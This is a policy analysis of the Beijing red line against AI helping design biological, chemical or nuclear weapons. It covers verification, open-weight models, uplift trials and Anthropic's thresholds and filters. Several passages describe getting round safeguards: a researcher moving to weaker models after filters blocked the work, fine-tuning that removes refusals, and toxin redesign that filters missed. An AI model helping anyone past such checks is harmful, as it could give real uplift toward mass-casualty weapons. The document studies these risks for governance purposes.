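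Full verification of the line therefore looks out of reach. Inspectors could still confirm that a developer ran agreed tests on a particular model and got the results it reported. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a first step towards this, if it happens. Stopping terrorists requires less outside verification, because a government that wants to keep pathogens from them has its own reasons to test its companies' models, with or without foreign inspectors. The Beijing statement also covers states, and that part is harder to verify because a government has no such reason to expose its own weapons research.

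### The same knowledge serves medicine

A model that knew too little biology to help design a pathogen would also be poor at helping to design vaccines. The viruses that American researchers made in August 2026 kill harmful bacteria, but the ability to design them is at least related to the ability to design viruses that harm people. Lewis concludes that it is hard to write controls on biological weapons that are not "unnecessarily restrictive". The same objection applies to any limit on what AI systems can do, and the obvious alternative is to prohibit harmful uses instead.

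Most governments outside the United States and China seem to prefer that alternative. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules for AI models that can perform many different tasks. Its "middle powers" are places, including the European Union, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models. It finds that prohibitions there address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". The count covers all prohibitions, not only those on weapons.

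A limit on use and a limit on capability hold different people responsible. Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, gets good instructions and starts buying ingredients. Under a limit on use, the student has committed a crime, but the company that made the chatbot perhaps has not. Under a limit on capability, the company should never have released a chatbot that could give those instructions, even if no one ever asked for them. The limit on use leaves honest chemists free to work, and it applies whichever model the student uses, including a foreign one. But the police have to find the student before an attack, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who is prepared to die.

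A limit on the use of a model can apply to weapons before anyone is harmed. Countries that have carried out their duties under the two conventions punish people for developing or possessing these weapons, so the police can arrest the student long before an attack. But the limit still applies only once someone has bad intentions, and by then the model may have a great many users.

A limit on capability applies earlier, but it also restricts people who mean no harm, and it can miss dangers that arise when models are combined. One model might suggest a molecule while another plans its manufacture, and neither alone would cross the line. Middle powers have another reason to avoid such limits, because they cannot easily regulate a model while a foreign company is training it. Their choice to avoid them is therefore weak evidence that limits on capability do not work.

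Supporters of a red line can partly answer the dual-use problem. Much of medicine does not need the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily between people, and developers could restrict that knowledge to approved laboratories, as the London statement of April 2026 recommended. A government that adopted the Beijing clause would probably have to add an exception for such laboratories.

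### The danger lies in human intentions

A dangerous ability does harm only when someone decides to use it. Nathan Paxton, who directs work on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, applied this point to states in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during the September meeting. He wrote that it is not obvious that a state would find biological weapons useful, because although they are cheap and potentially devastating, they are also slow and unpredictable. A state that wants them is usually pursuing some larger goal, such as security, prestige or the survival of its regime. Its interest in the weapons is likely to change when that goal changes, but a limit on AI does not address the goal.

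Paxton's main worry was misperception. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts, tend to assume the worst, and carry suspicion from one area of rivalry into others. Prominent Americans want to keep the most advanced AI from China, and some also say AI might end humanity. Chinese leaders could reasonably find that combination threatening, whatever reassurances they hear, and might suspect that the United States wanted biological weapons as well. If they responded with precautions that looked aggressive to American leaders, each side would be arming against a danger it had partly created, which political scientists call a *security dilemma*.

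The trade penalties that the Beijing signatories proposed could make this worse. If the Chinese or American government failed an audit run mainly by people from the other country, it might see the penalties as an attempt to hold it back.

But Paxton's reasoning gives some support to a mutual red line, and he was not arguing against red lines. If both countries accepted the same limit and showed each other how they tested for it, each would have less reason to fear the other. His account of motives also applies mainly to states. A terrorist group that already wants mass casualties will still want them if relations between Washington and Beijing improve, and a limit on capability may be one of the few measures available against it.

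Intentions are also hard to observe. Paxton himself says that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about what the user wants. He describes how Anthropic tried to judge this from technical signs, such as whether a request involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and from social ones, such as the user's country, the standing of their institution and any attempt to hide their identity. Such a check could pass a careful attacker with a respectable job and fail an honest researcher at an obscure institute. A limit on capability avoids this guesswork, which is a strong reason to have one in addition to laws against misuse.

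Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the Beijing statement, has argued that people need red lines too. This is a fair criticism of how the statement frames the problem, because the signatories forbade AI systems to help with weapons but set no line for the user who tricks a model into helping or the manager who releases it knowing what it can do. National laws based on the two conventions fill part of this gap, but they may not cover someone who strips the safeguards from a model and passes it to strangers without any particular weapon in mind.

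### The line is too weak

Anyone who takes the danger seriously could also complain that the Beijing statement sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Most governments have not set one either. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. None of those jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models has the power to act on its findings.

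As a group of scientists, the signatories could not bind anyone, but they did ask governments for institutions with enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. Arms control has also become stricter in stages before. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but governments did not agree on a treaty against possessing them until 1972.

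Models with downloadable weights are a harder problem. The developer cannot recall copies of the weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see requests, block users or switch the model off. They can also train the model a little further to stop it refusing dangerous requests or to teach it more biology.

The statement's roadmap could deal with downloadable models only before publication, when a company would have to show that its model would not cross the line. If a model stays on the company's computers, the company could point to filters and monitoring. Those arguments fail for a model that anybody can download, so testers would have to examine it as an attacker would have it, with its safeguards removed and perhaps with extra training. The company would have to show that even then the model gave little help with weapons.

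Once a model has been published, the roadmap offers very little control over it. Barring a country's products from world markets does not stop people from downloading a free file, although the threat might deter a company that also sells other services abroad. Registration would miss many modified versions, because adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The Beijing signatories dropped two demands from the first IDAIS statement. One, shutting down every copy of an offending system, would have been almost impossible once thousands of strangers had the file. The other, a duty to register derivatives, would at least have given regulators a rule to enforce against companies that build openly on other people's models.

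A regulator who followed the roadmap strictly would let some companies offer a model over the internet but forbid them to publish its weights. That would be uncomfortable for Xue and Zhang, the signatories who support open-source AI.

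## Has AI substantially raised anyone's ability to make such weapons?

The arguments for and against the red line both depend on how much AI already helps people who might want such weapons. The signatories drew the line early enough if AI helps these people little, but some companies may already have crossed it if AI helps them a great deal. Most of the evidence comes from biology, and it differs between novices and trained scientists.

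### Why "substantially" needs a number

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The rate triples, though it rises by only 0.2 percentage points, and the expected number of successes goes from one to three. The public would probably care most about the expected number of successes, which depends on how many people try. If ten people tried, it would go from 0.01 to 0.03, and most likely nobody would succeed with or without AI.

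Now suppose that AI raises a state laboratory's chance of success from 80% to 90%. That is an increase of only an eighth, but in percentage points it is fifty times the novices' gain. A regulator who compares ratios will therefore worry more about novices than about states, while comparing percentage points leads to the opposite ranking. AI may also help states and experts mainly by saving time, which a success rate does not measure.

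The increase also depends on the baseline. If the 1,000 novices can already download a free model that gets them to 0.25%, a new model adds only 0.05 percentage points.

Such small rates are almost impossible to measure. A trial would need several thousand people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and no responsible researcher would ask them to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on this subject may also break national security laws or the two weapons conventions. Researchers therefore usually measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

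### From written plans to the laboratory

Two studies of this question appeared in January 2024, shortly before the signatories met in Beijing. At RAND, an American research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The published evidence suggested that AI had not yet crossed the red line, although neither study involved laboratory work.

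Later results were less reassuring. According to Bengio and colleagues, in a 2025 Anthropic trial Claude Opus 4 gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. They call the overall evidence "mixed" and warn that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and soon became outdated.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and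 OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 people with it (5.2%). The completion rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

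The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of participants would finish without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were signs that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although chance could explain each difference. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached each of 21 steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on novices in mid-2025 unlikely, but it does not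 rule out a doubling, which a regulator could reasonably call substantial.

Even a successful participant would still have been far from making a weapon. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also did not cover using a weapon, which Lewis considers the hard part.

### What the trial can show about newer models

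By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. How far the result still holds depends on why the AI group did no better. Some of the difficulty lay in the manual work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn to handle living cells more easily by watching than by reading. A newer model would not remove this obstacle just by knowing more biology.

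But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Better models should make fewer such errors, and people are becoming more practised at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

High scores on written tests do not settle whether AI has substantially raised anyone's ability to make such weapons. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that AI models can outperform experts on tests of solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, already beat 94% of specialists on a virology test of this kind, according to Bengio and colleagues. The novices could use o3 for eight weeks and still mostly failed.

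A bigger change may be that AI agents can now operate specialised biological software, and sometimes laboratory equipment, on a user's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that helped to fund the trial, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents combined with such tools may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each separately. The novices in the 2025 trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, so the trial is good evidence that manual skill was a barrier then, but only weak evidence about someone who can hand part of the work to a machine.

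### Designing a virus

The trial has little bearing on the word "design" in the Beijing clause, because participants received the genetic sequences they were supposed to produce. The viruses that American researchers reported in August 2026 are better evidence on design. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes that work as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. This may overstate the work's novelty, since Bengio and colleagues had already described in February a significantly modified virus that a biological AI model had generated from scratch.

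The viruses in both cases infect bacteria, not people, and in August the researchers used a different kind of AI from a chatbot. Their work shows that AI has expanded what skilled biologists can design, but not that those biologists, let alone novices, could design a working weapon. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone has to make and test them, though this can still be much faster than designing by hand.

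How alarming this is depends partly on which stage of the work one considers decisive. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective". In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi, a former head of biosecurity at the White House, agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a line in 2026, but thinks the next important question is whether AI can carry a design into the physical world. He writes that a would-be attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers".

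This is awkward for the Beijing clause, because AI has advanced furthest in design, while attackers still face most of their obstacles at later stages. Panjabi argues that the world should agree in advance on observable warning signs and how to respond to each. One sign would be an order to a DNA manufacturer for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. Another would be proof that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Hong and colleagues looked for a similar effect in mid-2025 models and did not find it.

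In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines judgements about the present with forecasts, so it does not show how many think AI has already crossed the line.

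### What misuse cases add

AI companies can see what some of their users attempt outside the artificial conditions of trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases but did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

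The models gave different amounts of help. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The researcher used weaker models because Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger ones. Anthropic judged the weaker models' help to be mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete research grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments.

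These users were working scientists, and nobody knows what they would have achieved without AI. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves a lot of time, but the application may be a small part of a project that takes years in the laboratory. The five cases are also unusual, because the company chose its most notable ones. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

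The cases therefore show that some state-supported laboratories want the best American models enough to evade the restrictions on them, but they are weaker evidence that the models have raised anyone's ability to make weapons. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. But it wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it could no longer give this assurance about its current models.

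Bengio and colleagues report continuing disagreement over whether AI mostly empowers novices or makes experts more efficient. The IDAIS participants who met in London in 2026 worried about both. So far, the public evidence that AI helps is stronger for trained people, who can judge its answers and already have a laboratory in which to use them.

### Have companies crossed the line by their own standards?

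Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain existing weapons and deploy them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of extremely rare expertise to develop new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that capability tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

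CB-1 looks very much like the Beijing line, with "significantly help" in place of "substantially increase". But a company can treat a model as having reached CB-1 without finding that it has. Anthropic first applied stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them, and *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of Claude Mythos 5's release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use that model to develop such weapons. Treating Opus 5.5 as CB-1 therefore does not prove that it has crossed the Beijing line. However, the Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, and a company that treats its model as having reached CB-1 has not met that burden for the model itself, though it may hope to meet it with safeguards.

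Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 closely matches the clause's word "design", either. CB-1 covers known weapons, which somebody has already designed, so help with them falls mainly under the clause's reference to the two conventions. CB-2 is closer to "design" but requires far more than a substantial increase in ability. Anthropic made it more demanding in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company previously asked whether a model could significantly help threat actors with novel weapons, and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and says the change weakens Anthropic's policy. The company described the change as a clarification.

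When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model did not cross the company's CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If "significantly" means about the same as "substantially", Anthropic was describing a model that crosses the Beijing line but stays below CB-2, which is higher. This is the strongest public indication that an AI system has crossed the Beijing line, and it comes from a developer with a commercial reason not to exaggerate its product's danger. But it is an expert judgement, not a measurement like the one Hong and colleagues made.

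Such judgements rest on a few people. Outside reviewers of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2, but in *Review of the CB risk determination* they estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the people the model was compared with had perhaps two to ten times its resources. The reviewers found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and company leaders signed in October 2026, calls for independent assessments, but Panjabi writes that it is voluntary and largely leaves companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on.

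### Whether safeguards change the answer

Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned the model without safeguards, which most people never use. The company releases its most capable models in two versions. Claude Fable, for general use, has extra filters against dangerous work in biology, and Claude Mythos has a different level of safeguards.

The case of the researcher whom filters confined to weaker models suggests that filters can reduce uplift a good deal. But their designers meant them mainly to stop novices who want known weapons. In two of the five misuse cases, scientists redesigned toxins and similar compounds largely without interference, because the filters could not tell a possible medicine from a possible poison. Anthropic concluded that only programmes for trusted users could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities.

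Strict filters also get in the way of honest scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). People can also fail to switch filters on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months. This affected contractors and not the general public, so it is not evidence that anyone got help with a weapon, but it shows that a company can misjudge how well it is protected.

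Specialised biological tools, which matter most for design, are much less protected. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. They also cite a study which found that 23% of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and that more than three-fifths of those were fully open source.

Reliable filters would be enough to keep a system from crossing the Beijing red line if the line applies to the product rather than the model. But the signatories apparently thought a system could cross it before release, in which case Mythos 5 may have done so on Anthropic's own computers.

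### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Public evidence on chemical weapons is limited. Bengio and colleagues report that chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, and that developers sometimes withhold the results because they are sensitive. According to the outside reviewers, only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons. Researchers have shown that AI can propose more toxic molecules as well as safer medicines, but this doesn't show whether an attacker could make the toxic ones. The security experts in the September survey were more worried about pandemics than chemical attacks, which may partly explain why chemical risks have been tested less.

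There is even less evidence about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 do not cover them, and none of the trials described here measured help with nuclear design. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so outside researchers could not easily set a fair test or publish the answers. The main obstacle for most would-be builders is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. A nuclear-armed state already has the material, so AI could help it most with design. Its own weapons laboratories are best placed to measure that help, and they have little reason to publish the result.
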